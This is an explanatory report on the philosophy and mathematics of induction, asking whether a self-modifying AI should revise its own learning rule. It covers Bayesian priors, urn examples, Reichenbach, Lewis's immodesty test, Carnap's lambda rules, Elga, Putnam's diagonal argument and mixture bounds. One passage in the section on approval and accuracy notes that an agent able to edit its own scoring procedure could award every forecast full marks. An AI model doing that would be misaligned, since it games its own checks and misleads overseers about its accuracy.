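# Induction About Induction: Whether a Self-Improving AI Should Revise Its Own Learning Rule

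## What it means to revise a learning rule

An artificial intelligence that learns by induction uses the cases it has observed to form expectations about cases it has not. If it can also rewrite its own program, it can change the code that turns observations into expectations. To decide whether to install a replacement for that code, it must predict how well the replacement would do on future data, and it can make that prediction only with the code it may replace. Philosophers have known a version of this problem since the eighteenth century, when David Hume asked what justifies reasoning from past experience to the future. Logicians, statisticians and computer scientists have since formalized it in several ways, and some of them have written programs that edit their own learning procedures.

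The AI would be revising its *learning rule*, a systematic procedure that takes evidence and returns beliefs or predictions. Philosophers call this an inductive method. Wesley Salmon's *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957) counts as inductive any non-deductive rule for drawing conclusions about matters of fact, as long as it never leads from consistent premises to a contradiction. Even a rule that ignores the past altogether qualifies. *Self-modification* is a change that an agent makes to its own program, including the part that learns. The *successor* is the agent that results, or a separate agent that the original builds to carry on its work.

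### An urn and two priors

Many of the exact treatments concern Bayesian reasoners. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. When evidence arrives it applies *conditionalization*: the new probability of a hypothesis H is its old probability given the evidence E. Bayes' rule supplies the number,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

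where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To predict the next observation, as Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out, the reasoner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses and weights each by its new probability.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay about how far a mind can justify its own ways of reasoning, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives an example of how much depends on the prior. Nine draws from an urn of red and white balls yield 3 red and 6 white, and the problem is to estimate the probability that the tenth ball will be red.

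One reasoner believes that the urn-maker picked a number θ at random between 0 and 1, favouring no value, and that each draw comes up red with probability θ. A particular run of nine draws with 3 red and 6 white then has probability θ³(1−θ)⁶. Conditionalization multiplies the flat prior by this quantity, which moves most of the probability towards values of θ near one third. Averaging θ over the result, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, gives

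P(red next) = ∫ θ⁴(1−θ)⁶ dθ / ∫ θ³(1−θ)⁶ dθ = 4/11.

After seeing r red balls in n draws, the reasoner assigns a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) to the next ball being red. This is the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814, so this report calls the reasoner the Laplacean.

Another reasoner, the fixed-stock reasoner, is certain that the urn began with exactly 10 red and 10 white balls and that nobody puts a ball back. Three red balls are gone, so 7 of the 11 balls left are red, and its answer is 7/11.

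Before any draw, both would have put the probability of red at 1/2. After the same nine balls, the Laplacean puts it at about 0.36 and the fixed-stock reasoner at about 0.64. Neither made a mistake, since both conditionalized on the same data by the same arithmetic. After nine draws, their two probabilities add up to 1 however many red balls have been drawn. If that number is r, the Laplacean's probability is (r + 1)/11 and the fixed-stock reasoner's is (10 − r)/11.

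The fixed-stock reasoner reaches the opposite conclusion because it is certain of the urn's contents, not because the sampling is without replacement. Zabell (1989) recounts that the philosopher C. D. Broad repeated Laplace's analysis in 1918 for a finite urn sampled without replacement. If every possible composition of that urn is equally probable beforehand, the chance of red on the next draw is again (r + 1)/(n + 2).

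A prior can also block learning entirely. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, imagines a monkey that fills an urn with ten balls, each red with probability 1/4 regardless of the others. Someone who is sure of this and draws three red balls in a row will still give the fourth a 1/4 chance of being red. Likewise, a reasoner who gives every possible sequence of two colours the same probability will always give each colour a 1/2 chance of coming next. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, points out that no amount of evidence will wash out this prior.

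The prior is part of the learning rule, because conditionalization alone does not settle whether a run of white balls makes red more probable, less probable or neither. The probability calculus does not determine which prior is correct, and Henderson reports that philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument, independent of experience, for a single correct prior. An agent that replaces its prior therefore changes how it learns, even if it goes on conditionalizing as before.

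A reasoner may sometimes have no alternative to revising its learning rule. If an eleventh red ball came out of the urn, the fixed-stock reasoner would have observed a sequence to which it had given probability zero. Bayes' rule would then require it to divide by zero, so conditionalization would give no forecast. To forecast the next ball, the reasoner would have to alter something that conditionalization does not change.

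### Where learning ends and revision begins

In ordinary learning, an agent changes its beliefs under a fixed rule. The Laplacean who goes from 1/2 to 4/11 has learned something about the urn. If the Laplacean had dropped the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) and used a different one for later predictions, the rule itself would have changed. Whether a change counts as a change of belief or a change of rule depends on how one describes the system.

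Yudkowsky (2007), in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, shows how to convert any program that predicts the next ball into a probability distribution over whole sequences. One multiplies the program's successive predictions. For the sequence red, white, white, red, red, a program running Laplace's formula gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. Doing this for every sequence of ten balls produces a table of 1,024 entries, which contains everything the program would ever predict about ten draws. A prior in this sense holds the starting information together with the manner of learning. (One reader of the essay replied that statisticians would call this object a model, and that the lines they draw inside it, between likelihoods, priors and priors over priors, are themselves unclear.)

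Now take a program that predicts by Laplace's formula for nine draws, then deletes the formula and forecasts the tenth ball as the fixed-stock reasoner would. This program also has a single table, complete before the first draw, from which all its forecasts follow by conditionalization. Laplace's formula gives any particular order of 3 red and 6 white balls probability 1/840, so the table's entry for that order followed by a red ball is 1/840 × 7/11 = 1/1,320. Without the edit, the entry would have been 1/840 × 4/11 = 1/2,310. An engineer who reads the code sees a self-modification, but when the program is described by its table, it had one rule throughout. Yudkowsky drew the general conclusion in the discussion under *Inductive Bias* that a prior over sequences does not update, because it does the updating, and that a self-modifying AI's rewrites are part of that prior.

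A program that edits its own learning rule can be described mathematically as a fixed table listing its response to every sequence of observations, provided that its edits depend only on the program and what it observes. If an engineer intervenes, or the program flips a coin, the table has to count the intervention or the coin flip as an observation. This description is of little use to the agent when it is deciding whether to make an edit. An agent that could read its own complete table would already know which code it was going to install and would have nothing left to decide. The agent actually has a compact program, some parts of which it can edit.

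The same ambiguity arises with neural networks. Training changes a network's weights, so the system modifies itself at every training step if the weights count as part of its program, but it has never modified its learning rule if that term covers only the training procedure. Both descriptions are correct. Anyone who claims that a system revises its learning rule therefore has to specify which part of the system stays fixed while the rest changes.

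### Hume's dilemma and the anti-inductive reasoner

Predictions about events, such as the colour of a ball, belong to the *object level*, and judgements about the rules that make those predictions belong to the *meta level*. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn attacked Laplace's formula by criticising an example from W. S. Jevons, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. A person sees a shark for the first time and notices a pilot fish beside it. With r = 1 and n = 1, the formula's object-level prediction is a probability of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, that the next shark will also have a pilot fish. Venn's meta-level complaint was that nobody can take seriously a rule so confident after a single case.

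In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked what could justify induction. He argued that every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the principle that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Deduction cannot establish this principle, because deduction (as he understood it) proves only what one cannot deny without contradiction, and one can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Arguing from experience that the principle will continue to hold because it has held so far is circular, since that inference already relies on the principle. Supporting this induction with a second, and the second with a third, replaces the circle with an infinite regress.

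Bayesian calculation does not avoid the dilemma. The step from prior and data to forecast is deductive, but the prior now contains the assumption about how the future relates to the past, as in the urn example. Hume did not conclude that people should stop making inductions or scrutinising them. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *The Problem of Induction*, cites a passage of the *Treatise* in which he advises correcting each judgement about an object by a further judgement about the understanding that produced it. John Stuart Mill was less worried by the circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the uniformity of nature is a second-order induction, drawn from the successes of ordinary inductions, and that it makes those inductions more certain.

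However, if that kind of mutual support were enough to justify a rule, it would also justify rules that nobody wants. An anti-inductive reasoner, for example, expects whatever has failed so far to succeed next. Salmon's version of the rule is roughly that if most examined cases of A have not been B, the next A will probably be B. He notes that the simplest rule of this sort leads to contradictions, but consistent ones exist. With two colours, we can get one by exchanging red and white in Laplace's formula, which makes the probability of red (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w white balls in n draws. For 3 red and 6 white, this gives 7/11, the same probability that the fixed-stock reasoner reached. But the fixed-stock reasoner has a belief about one urn and may expect the sunrise like anybody else, while the anti-inductive reasoner applies the rule to everything, including its own record.

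Beings whose prior leads them to expect past patterns to reverse will have a dismal record of prediction in a world as regular as ours. In Yudkowsky's telling, when asked why they keep a prior that never seems to work, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" The answer is sound by their own rule, under which a long run of failures is a reason to expect success.

Salmon compares this with the ordinary argument that induction has usually worked and will therefore probably work next time. Each argument uses the rule it defends, and both can start from true premises. People who hold the inductive and counter-inductive rules can look at the same history and each find their own rule confirmed, so neither argument helps an outsider tell which rule predicts better. Salmon argues that anyone who counts the record as evidence for the conclusion has already assumed that the rule is correct.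 Schurz finds the same pattern in other cases, such as a believer who trusts an authority because the authority vouches for its own reliability.

By its own standard, anti-induction is justified only while it fails. If its forecasts began to come true, their success would count against it, and the anti-inductive reasoner would have grounds to drop the rule just when it had become useful. Ordinary induction, by contrast, gains support from its successes and loses it through its failures. That is attractive, but it does not refute the anti-inductive reasoner, who would take the same comparison to favor anti-induction.

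### Approval, accuracy and the fixed part

An AI considering a change to its learning rule faces three questions, and the anti-inductive reasoner shows why they should be kept separate. The first is whether the agent, judging by its present rule, would approve the change. Suppose it scores forecasts by squared error, so that a forecast q for red receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the ball is red and q² if it is white. By the Laplacean's own probabilities, the forecast 4/11 has an expected penalty of 28/121, or about 0.23, and the rival forecast 7/11 has an expected penalty of 37/121, or about 0.31, so the Laplacean declines to switch. The fixed-stock reasoner, using its own probabilities, gets the same two figures with the forecasts exchanged and also declines. For the tenth ball, both show *reflective consistency*, which means that an agent examining its own rules by those rules sees no reason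 to replace them. The anti-inductive reasoner can also have this property in a regular world.

Whether the change would make the agent more accurate depends on what is in the urn. If the urn did start with ten balls of each colour, the Laplacean has rejected a revision that would have cut its expected squared error by about a quarter. Yudkowsky, who thinks that a mind can only examine its reasoning with the reasoning it has, therefore treats reflective consistency as a by-product of trying to get things right, not as the aim. An agent's own judgements can easily agree without being accurate, and in the discussion of *Priors as Mathematical Objects* he compares such agreement to that of five city maps that match one another but may not match the city.

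Some part of the learning rule may need to stay beyond revision. In the comparison above, the squared-error score used to judge the two forecasts was fixed. An agent that could also edit the score could choose one that gives every forecast full marks, and then any learning rule would pass. A designer can prevent this by locking the scoring procedure, but then the agent cannot repair a mistake in the locked part, even if it comes to recognise it. If nothing is locked, every mistake can in principle be repaired, but a single bad edit to the part that judges edits will distort every later judgement. Perhaps the agent could use the other parts to check each revision, so that every part is open to revision and none judges changes to itself. Whether that is safer than a lock depends on how the parts are built and on what anyone can prove or measure about them before the edit takes effect.

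## Philosophers test induction by induction, 1938 to 1974

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach described how one induction can correct another. He started from what philosophers call the straight rule, which says that if an event has occurred in m of n observed cases, its long-run frequency should be estimated as m/n and updated as new cases arrive. Reichenbach called each estimate a *posit*, a bet that the reasoner acts on without yet knowing how likely it is to be right. To find out, the reasoner looks at how similar posits have fared. This is a second-level induction, in which the cases are earlier estimates rather than events.

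Reichenbach used carbon as an example. Chemists had repeatedly heated it without melting it, so the straight rule, applied to carbon alone, predicts that it never melts. But other substances that stayed solid at moderate temperatures had melted at higher ones, which is a reason to distrust the prediction about carbon.

An example with urns shows how to calculate the correction. Suppose a reasoner draws four balls from an urn, putting each one back before the next draw, and all four are red. The straight rule estimates that every ball in the urn is red. But the reasoner has already emptied a hundred urns from the same workshop and found that 90 were half red and 10 were three-quarters red. Applied to urns instead of balls, the straight rule gives the two types probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of drawing four reds in a row is 1/16 from a half-red urn and 81/256 from a three-quarters-red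 urn. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this urn is half red is now 0.64, and the probability that it is three-quarters red is 0.36. The probability that the next ball will be red is therefore 0.64 × 1/2 + 0.36 × 3/4 = 0.59. The record of earlier urns has lowered the estimate from 1 to 0.59 without any more draws from this urn.

The figures 0.9 and 0.1 are also posits. A third level, comparing workshops, could correct them, but any finite chain of corrections ends in an uncorrected estimate. Reichenbach accepted this and called the last estimate a blind posit. He defended it pragmatically. If the frequency settles towards a limit, anyone who keeps applying the straight rule will eventually estimate that limit as closely as they like, and if there is no limit, no method can find one. He also argued that if a clairvoyant could foresee events, we could discover this by induction from the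 clairvoyant's record, an idea that Schurz's meta-induction later developed.

This defence does not single out the straight rule. Laplace's (m + 1)/(n + 2) approaches the same limit, and so do infinitely many other formulas, which can disagree by any amount after any finite number of observations. An agent choosing between learning rules must predict from finitely many observations, and Reichenbach's argument gives it no reason to prefer one of these formulas to another.

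### Arguments that support their own rule

Max Black, a philosopher at Cornell, thought in the 1950s that an inductive rule could gain support from its own use. His rule was roughly to infer that the next A will probably be B if most As examined under a wide variety of conditions have been B. He then applied the rule to itself, arguing that because it had led from true premises to a true conclusion in most examined cases, its next use would probably succeed too.

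Critics called this circular. Black replied that the conclusion is not among the premises, which only describe past uses. Philosophers now distinguish two kinds of circularity. An argument is *premise-circular* if one already has to accept its conclusion in order to accept its premises. Black's argument is *rule-circular*, meaning that it uses a rule to reach the conclusion that the same rule is reliable.

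Whether rule-circularity is harmless depends on what justification requires. Henderson describes an externalist defence, due to James Van Cleve, on which a reliable rule yields justified beliefs even if the person using it has no prior reason to think it reliable. If that is right, someone whose rule is reliable can use it to learn that it is. Marc Lange has set out a second defence, that nothing is more basic than a fundamental form of reasoning, so one can ask only that it support its own use. Deduction is in the same position. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts p, and accepts that p implies q, but will not conclude q. Achilles offers the missing rule as an extra premise, and the tortoise accepts it but still will not conclude q, which shows that no premise can make a reasoner use a rule.

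But bad rules also pass this test. Salmon's counter-inductive reasoner can use a record of failures to construct an argument parallel to Black's. Peter Achinstein raised a similar objection in 1962 with a plainly fallacious rule: from "No F is G" and "Some G are H", infer "All F are H". No argument that follows this rule has only one premise, and some arguments with only one premise are valid. Applied to these two true premises, the rule yields the absurd conclusion that all arguments that follow it are valid.

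David Papineau, who defends the inductive justification of induction, concedes that it persuades neither the sceptic nor the counter-inductive reasoner. According to Henderson, he replies that the argument is "not supposed to do very much", and that it is useful as a check on whether our beliefs are consistent. Induction could fail this check if it had a record of failures, so an AI that ran the check could discover that its learning rule was doing badly. But passing would show little, because the counter-inductive rule would pass too.

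In *Choice and Chance* (1966), Brian Skyrms set out a version of the inductive justification in which no rule has to support itself. Arguments about ordinary things belong to level 1, arguments about level-1 arguments belong to level 2, and so on, with a separate rule for each level. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions made with the level-1 rule were right. By the level-2 rule, that record is evidence that the next level-1 prediction will probably be right. The level-2 rule has the same form as the level-1 rule but is a different rule, so the argument does not use the rule it supports. The record of level-2 predictions supports the level-2 rule in the same way, by a level-3 rule.

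The level-2 rule can also give the reasoner grounds to replace the level-1 rule while still trusting the level-2 rule. It would do so if the level-1 rule had been right only 100 times, because it would then predict another failure. Skyrms used the same separation of levels against Reichenbach's argument about the clairvoyant. If the straight rule correctly identifies the clairvoyant as reliable, it has succeeded at level 2, in choosing a predictor, but it may still do badly at level 1, in predicting events.

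Skyrms saw that counter-induction also has levels. A counter-inductive reasoner whose first 1,000 predictions include 900 failures will infer at level 2 that the next prediction will probably succeed. That inference has failed as often as the predictions did, so the reasoner infers at level 3 that the level 2 inference will probably succeed next time. Each level is supported by the one above, but an actual reasoner has only finitely many levels, so the highest has no support. Skyrms's hierarchy therefore avoids circularity by postponing the justification, and it does so equally well for inductive and counter-inductive reasoners.

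### Lewis's test

The philosopher David Lewis replaced these informal checks with a calculation in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). A learning rule gives each hypothesis a probability, and one can use those probabilities to estimate any quantity. To estimate a racehorse's speed, for example, one multiplies each possible speed by its probability and adds the results. The accuracy of a learning rule is also a quantity that depends on what the world is like, so one can use a rule C to estimate the accuracy of any rule, including C itself.

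In Lewis's terminology, C *recommends* C′ if no rival has a higher accuracy than C′ by C's estimate. If C recommends itself, it is *immodest*. Whether a rule is immodest depends on the rivals it is compared with, the measure of accuracy, and the evidence.

Lewis compared choosing a rule to choosing between consumer magazines that rank one another as well as products. A shopper who wants the best magazine has to decide which ranking to believe, and each magazine may put a different one first. When a rule ranks itself first, that is little evidence that it is the best. Lewis borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker, in which a fortune-teller checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, and sees that it is.

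Lewis argued that if someone wants to be accurate and finds that the rule they trust gives a rival a higher estimated accuracy, they have a reason to switch to the rival. If the rival gives yet another rule a higher estimate, they should switch again. They can stop switching only when they reach an immodest rule. Lewis therefore treated immodesty as necessary for a good learning rule but not sufficient, and how much the immodesty test achieves depends on how many rules pass it.

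### Carnap's lambda rules

To find out, Lewis applied the test to a family of rules that Rudolf Carnap had described in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). The rules apply to things that each belong to one of k kinds, such as balls of k colours. To predict the kind of the next thing, a lambda rule adds λ imaginary observations to the real sample, λ/k of each kind, and takes the frequency in the combined sample. If s things have been observed and s_i of them were of kind i, then

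P(next thing is of kind i) = (s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ).

The number λ measures caution. With λ = 0 there are no imaginary observations, and the formula is Reichenbach's straight rule. With two kinds and λ = 2, it is Laplace's (r + 1)/(n + 2). As λ grows, the imaginary sample counts for more relative to the real one, and when λ is infinite the prediction is always 1/k, whatever the reasoner has seen.

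The family is less arbitrary than it may look. Henderson traces it to W. E. Johnson's 1932 assumption that the probability of observing a given kind next depends only on how many things have been observed and how many were of that kind. With three or more kinds, this assumption leads to formulas of Carnap's type but does not fix λ. A reasoner who accepts everything Carnap required must therefore still choose λ, and Lewis hoped that requiring immodesty would determine its value.

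He measured accuracy as Carnap had. Imagine taking every possible sample of t things from the universe, using a rule on each sample to estimate how common every kind is, squaring the errors and averaging them. Let R be the sum of the squares of the true frequencies, which is 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/k if all the kinds are equally common. If t is small compared with the universe, the average error of the rule with parameter λ is approximately

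[t(1 − R) + λ²(R − 1/k)] / [k(t + λ)²].

The first term in the numerator comes from chance, since a small sample rarely has exactly the proportions of the whole. The second comes from the imaginary observations, which pull every estimate towards 1/k. A large λ helps in a mixed universe, where R is near 1/k and the pull does little harm. In a nearly uniform universe, samples rarely mislead, so a large λ only makes the estimates worse. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of λ as (1 − R)/(R − 1/k), which does not depend on the sample size t.

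A reasoner who knew R would have no need to estimate it. Lewis therefore used the rule under examination to calculate an expected value of R on the available evidence. If E is this expected value, the rule recommends the lambda rule with parameter

λ′ = (1 − E) / (E − 1/k).

### Following the advice to zero

Suppose, for example, that a very large universe contains two kinds of thing, and that a sample of four things are all of one kind. Because the universe is so large, R is the chance that two things picked at random are of the same kind, so E is the probability, according to the rule, that the next two things will match each other.

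Suppose the reasoner starts with λ = 2, which is Laplace's rule. The probability that the next two things both match the sample is 5/6 × 6/7 = 15/21. The probability that both are of the other kind is 1/6 × 2/7 = 1/21. So E = 16/21, and λ′ = (5/21)/(16/21 − 1/2) = 10/11, or about 0.91. Laplace's rule therefore recommends a less cautious rule than itself. For any λ and this sample, the same steps give

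λ′ = λ(4 + λ/2) / (10 + λ/2).

The multiplier of λ is always less than 1, so the recommended value is always lower than the current one unless that is already 0. A reasoner who follows each recommendation in turn, while looking at the same four things, gets these results:

| Current λ | Probability that the fifth thing matches | Recommended λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.91 |
| 0.91 | 0.907 | 0.39 |
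| 0.39 | 0.956 | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | 0.981 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.992 | 0.03 |

As the sequence approaches λ = 0, the reasoner approaches certainty that the fifth thing will match. It has received no new evidence and has become more confident only by repeatedly asking which rule would be more accurate.

Lewis proved that exactly one lambda rule is immodest on any complete description of a sample. If the sample is empty or all of one kind, that rule has λ = 0. Its user is certain, even with no evidence, that any two things will be of the same kind, and after seeing a single thing is certain that the next will match it. Lewis thought trusting such a rule would be plainly unreasonable, so in these cases no lambda rule was both immodest and acceptable.

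The advice can be sensible when the sample is mixed. If nine things out of ten are of one kind, Lewis's equation changes a reasoner's λ from 2 to 1.05, then 0.77, then 0.70, converging to 2/3. The probability that the next thing will be of the common kind is then 7/8, between Laplace's 5/6 and the observed 9/10. With a small sample of three things of one kind and one of the other, however, the recommended values rise from 2 to 3.2 to about 4.3. They stop rising at a value that depends on the size of the universe, and in a large enough universe the reasoner ends up almost ignoring the sample, which is the opposite absurdity.

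Lewis held on to immodesty because he could not see how someone could knowingly keep using a rule that, by its own estimate, was less accurate than a rival. He considered looking beyond the lambda rules, some of whose assumptions Carnap had found only plausible, but he preferred to reject Carnap's measure of accuracy. Carnap had adopted that measure from statistical practice without arguing for it, and Lewis thought it was a good reason to drop the measure that it led to the rule with λ = 0.

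### Spielman's repair and its cost

The problem turned out to be how Lewis applied the measure. In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Stephen Spielman argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up the equations. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), describes the remedy. An estimate of a rule's accuracy on some evidence should disregard how the rule would perform in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out.

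A reasoner who has seen four matching things will never have to predict from a first sample split two and two. Lewis's average still includes the errors the rule would make from such a sample. This in effect counts the evidence twice. The reasoner uses the four things to conclude that the universe is probably close to uniform, picks the λ that would suit someone starting from scratch in that kind of universe, and then applies that λ to the same four things.

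The table above shows what changes when the reasoner considers only the prediction it actually has to make. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the fifth thing will match. By that probability, forecasting 5/6 has an expected squared error of about 0.139. The recommended rule, with λ = 10/11, forecasts 49/54, which has an expected squared error of about 0.144. Laplace's rule now favours itself. In general, someone whose probability is p and who announces q instead expects an additional squared error of (p − q)², so no other forecast can look better than their own. (A later theorem extends this result from single forecasts to conditionalization as a policy.)

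Spielman proved that every lambda rule is immodest on any evidence once the estimate disregards excluded circumstances. This removes the slide to zero, but the test can no longer choose between the rules, and Spielman concluded that Lewis's criterion was of no value. For example, with two kinds of thing and λ = 1,000, the rule still gives a probability of only 600/1,100, or about 0.55, that the next thing will match after a hundred matching things in a row, whereas Laplace's rule gives 101/102. Yet when the λ = 1,000 rule is used to estimate the accuracy of both, its own estimated accuracy is higher. An AI that used it to decide whether to switch to a faster-learning rule would not switch.

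The result also depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring. A reasoner whose probability is 5/6 then expects a penalty of about 0.28 for forecasting 5/6, but only about 0.17 for forecasting 1. Even after Spielman's repair, this reasoner would want to announce certainty. So Lewis was right that the choice of accuracy measure matters, although squared error did not cause the problem in his own example.

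### Elga's argument that a fundamental rule must exempt itself

Lewis had held that one cannot stably trust a rule that recommends a rival. Adam Elga later argued, in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), that such a rule is incoherent. He was discussing what to do when someone equally well informed and able reaches the opposite conclusion. On *conciliatory* views, one should always move at least a little towards the other person's opinion. But able philosophers also disagree about conciliatory views, so anyone who holds one has to become less confident of it.

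Elga adapts Lewis's magazine example to explain what is wrong with that. Suppose *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X and also recommends following *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. A learning rule can have the same problem. Suppose rule M requires belief state X after lightning and then a rainbow, but also requires switching to rule N after the lightning. If N requires a different belief state, Y, after the same lightning and rainbow, then someone who sees both cannot obey M, because M requires X directly and Y by way of N.

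Becoming less sure of a rule without abandoning it does not avoid the conflict. Elga points out that a person who starts to doubt a conciliatory view will respond differently to later disagreements. That already changes the person's learning rule, and for some rival views the new rule conflicts with the original.

Elga concluded that a *fundamental* rule, one that no other rule governs or evaluates, must be dogmatic about its own correctness. Conciliation should therefore apply to disagreements about the weather and politics, but not to disagreements about conciliation itself. He denied that this exception was arbitrary. If *Consumer Reports* ranked itself first every year, a reader might accuse the editors of favouritism, but they could answer that recommending a magazine with different advice about toasters would contradict their own advice.

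The requirement is as easy to satisfy as Lewis's. Elga notes that the stubborn view, on which disagreement is never a reason to change one's mind, meets it without any special exception. Consistency requires that a fundamental rule not call for its own rejection, but it doesn't help a designer decide which rule should be fundamental.

Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, objects that Elga has justified only half of his view. The usual argument for conciliation is that an able person's disagreement is evidence that one has made a mistake. This argument applies equally when the disagreement is about conciliation. Anyone who accepts both it and Elga's argument for the exception is left with contradictory conclusions and no explanation of how to reconcile them.

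Blessenohl also examines a defence of the exception by the philosopher John Pittard. Alice is a conciliationist, and Bob, whose judgement she respects as much as her own, thinks conciliationism is false. If Alice lowers her confidence in conciliationism to 1/2, she defers to Bob's opinion but reasons from a principle he rejects. If she keeps her confidence, she ignores his opinion but avoids relying on that principle. Pittard sees no reason to rank one kind of deference above the other, so in his view a commitment to deference gives Alice no reason to lower her confidence.

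Blessenohl replies that the usual argument for conciliation concerns evidence of error, and he does not think it supports treating the two kinds of deference as equals. He adds that Bob may have only some doubts about conciliationism. Pittard's reasoning would then imply that Alice should lower her confidence somewhat, and a rule that exempts itself only some of the time is inconsistent for the reason Elga gave. David Christensen accepts that different ideals of good reasoning can make conflicting demands here, but holds that each ideal is correct. Worsnip, in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, proposes a view that is moderate at every level, on which disagreements call for varying degrees of revision, from radical to practically none. Such a view needs no sharp exception for itself, but if it ever recommends even a slight move towards a rule that conflicts with it, its defenders have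 to answer Elga's point about partial rejection.

Elga's argument still allows self-modification, because he counts two rules as competitors only if they disagree about some experience still to come. Suppose M had always required state Y after lightning and a rainbow. A program following M could, without contradiction, replace its old code with N when it saw the lightning, as long as M and N agreed about everything that could happen afterwards. An AI can therefore consistently follow an instruction such as "use Laplace's formula until its error over a hundred predictions exceeds a set limit, then switch", since the switch is part of its original rule. Its designer has to include that condition beforehand. If the complete rule is to predict with λ = 1,000 forever, no run of bad predictions will lead the AI to replace it.

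## Rules that contain other rules: Putnam, Solomonoff and learned priors, from 1956

A designer might give an AI a single rule so general that it eventually picks up any pattern in its data, instead of planning every future switch of rule. In the mid-1950s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can be that general. He was attacking Carnap's attempt to define a measure of how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Putnam published the argument only in 1963. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) traces it to two requirements. The measure should eventually assign a high probability to the continuation of any pattern that a computer could generate, since good scientists would become confident of it. A computer should also be able to calculate the measure, or nobody could use it. Putnam showed that no measure meets both requirements.

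The proof is a *diagonal argument*, which uses the predictor to construct a sequence that it predicts badly. Suppose the predictor is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability that the next symbol will be 1. A second program can run the predictor before choosing each symbol, then write 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and write 1 otherwise. A computer can therefore generate the sequence, but the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2.

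The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever. Before any data, the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/2. A tie counts as a prediction of 1, so the first symbol is 0. The probability of 1 then drops to 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the third symbol is 0. The probability then falls to 2/5, so the fourth symbol is 1. Laplace's rule counts symbols and ignores their order, so it never learns to expect the alternation.

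A program cannot escape the argument by rewriting its own code. If a self-modifying AI always produces a forecast, and its edits depend only on its code and its data, then someone with a copy can run it, edits included, and write down the opposite of each forecast. The result is a computable sequence that the AI gets wrong at every step. Every AI of this kind therefore has computable patterns it will never learn, and its designer can only influence which ones. Such a sequence need not turn up in practice.

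Putnam thought scientists avoid the problem with a different method. They list hypotheses in the order people propose them and predict with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. But if a program generated the list, that program and the method would together form one computable predictor, and the sequence that defeats this predictor would be a hypothesis that never appears on the list.

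Carnap replied that he had so far treated only simple languages for describing observations, and that a later inductive logic could deal with theories. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a difficulty with richer languages, using a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that gives probabilities to sentences containing arithmetic. This framework gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1, so an arithmetical formula that defined all these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do this. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework, based on provability instead of truth. Arithmetic can define some of its probabilities, but a computer still cannot calculate them.

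### Mixtures and their loss bound

No program can learn every computable pattern, but one program can learn many of them by using a *mixture*, a weighted average of several predictors. The program treats the predictors as hypotheses and updates their weights by conditionalization. After each observation, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

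Suppose two rules start with weight 1/2 each. The first always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.9, and the second always gives it 0.5, so the mixture's first forecast for 1 is 0.7. After five 1s in a row, the first rule has given the sequence a probability of 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and the second has given it 0.5⁵ = 0.031. The first rule now has a weight of 0.95, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. If two 0s came next, the first rule's weight would fall to 0.43.

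A mixture can never do much worse than any of its members, if one measures errors by *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 costs 2. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their losses add, and the total loss on a sequence x is log₂ of 1 over the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole of x. Let M be the mixture and P a member that started with weight w. The mixture's probability for x is a sum over all its members, and P's share of that sum is w × P(x), so

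M(x) ≥ w × P(x), and therefore log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + log₂(1/w).

A member that started with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, whether there are a hundred forecasts or a billion. In the example above, the mixture has lost 1.69 bits after five 1s and the better rule 0.76. The difference of 0.93 is just inside the limit of 1 bit for a weight of 1/2. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from. (The excess loss is a form of regret, for which other methods have bounds of their own.)

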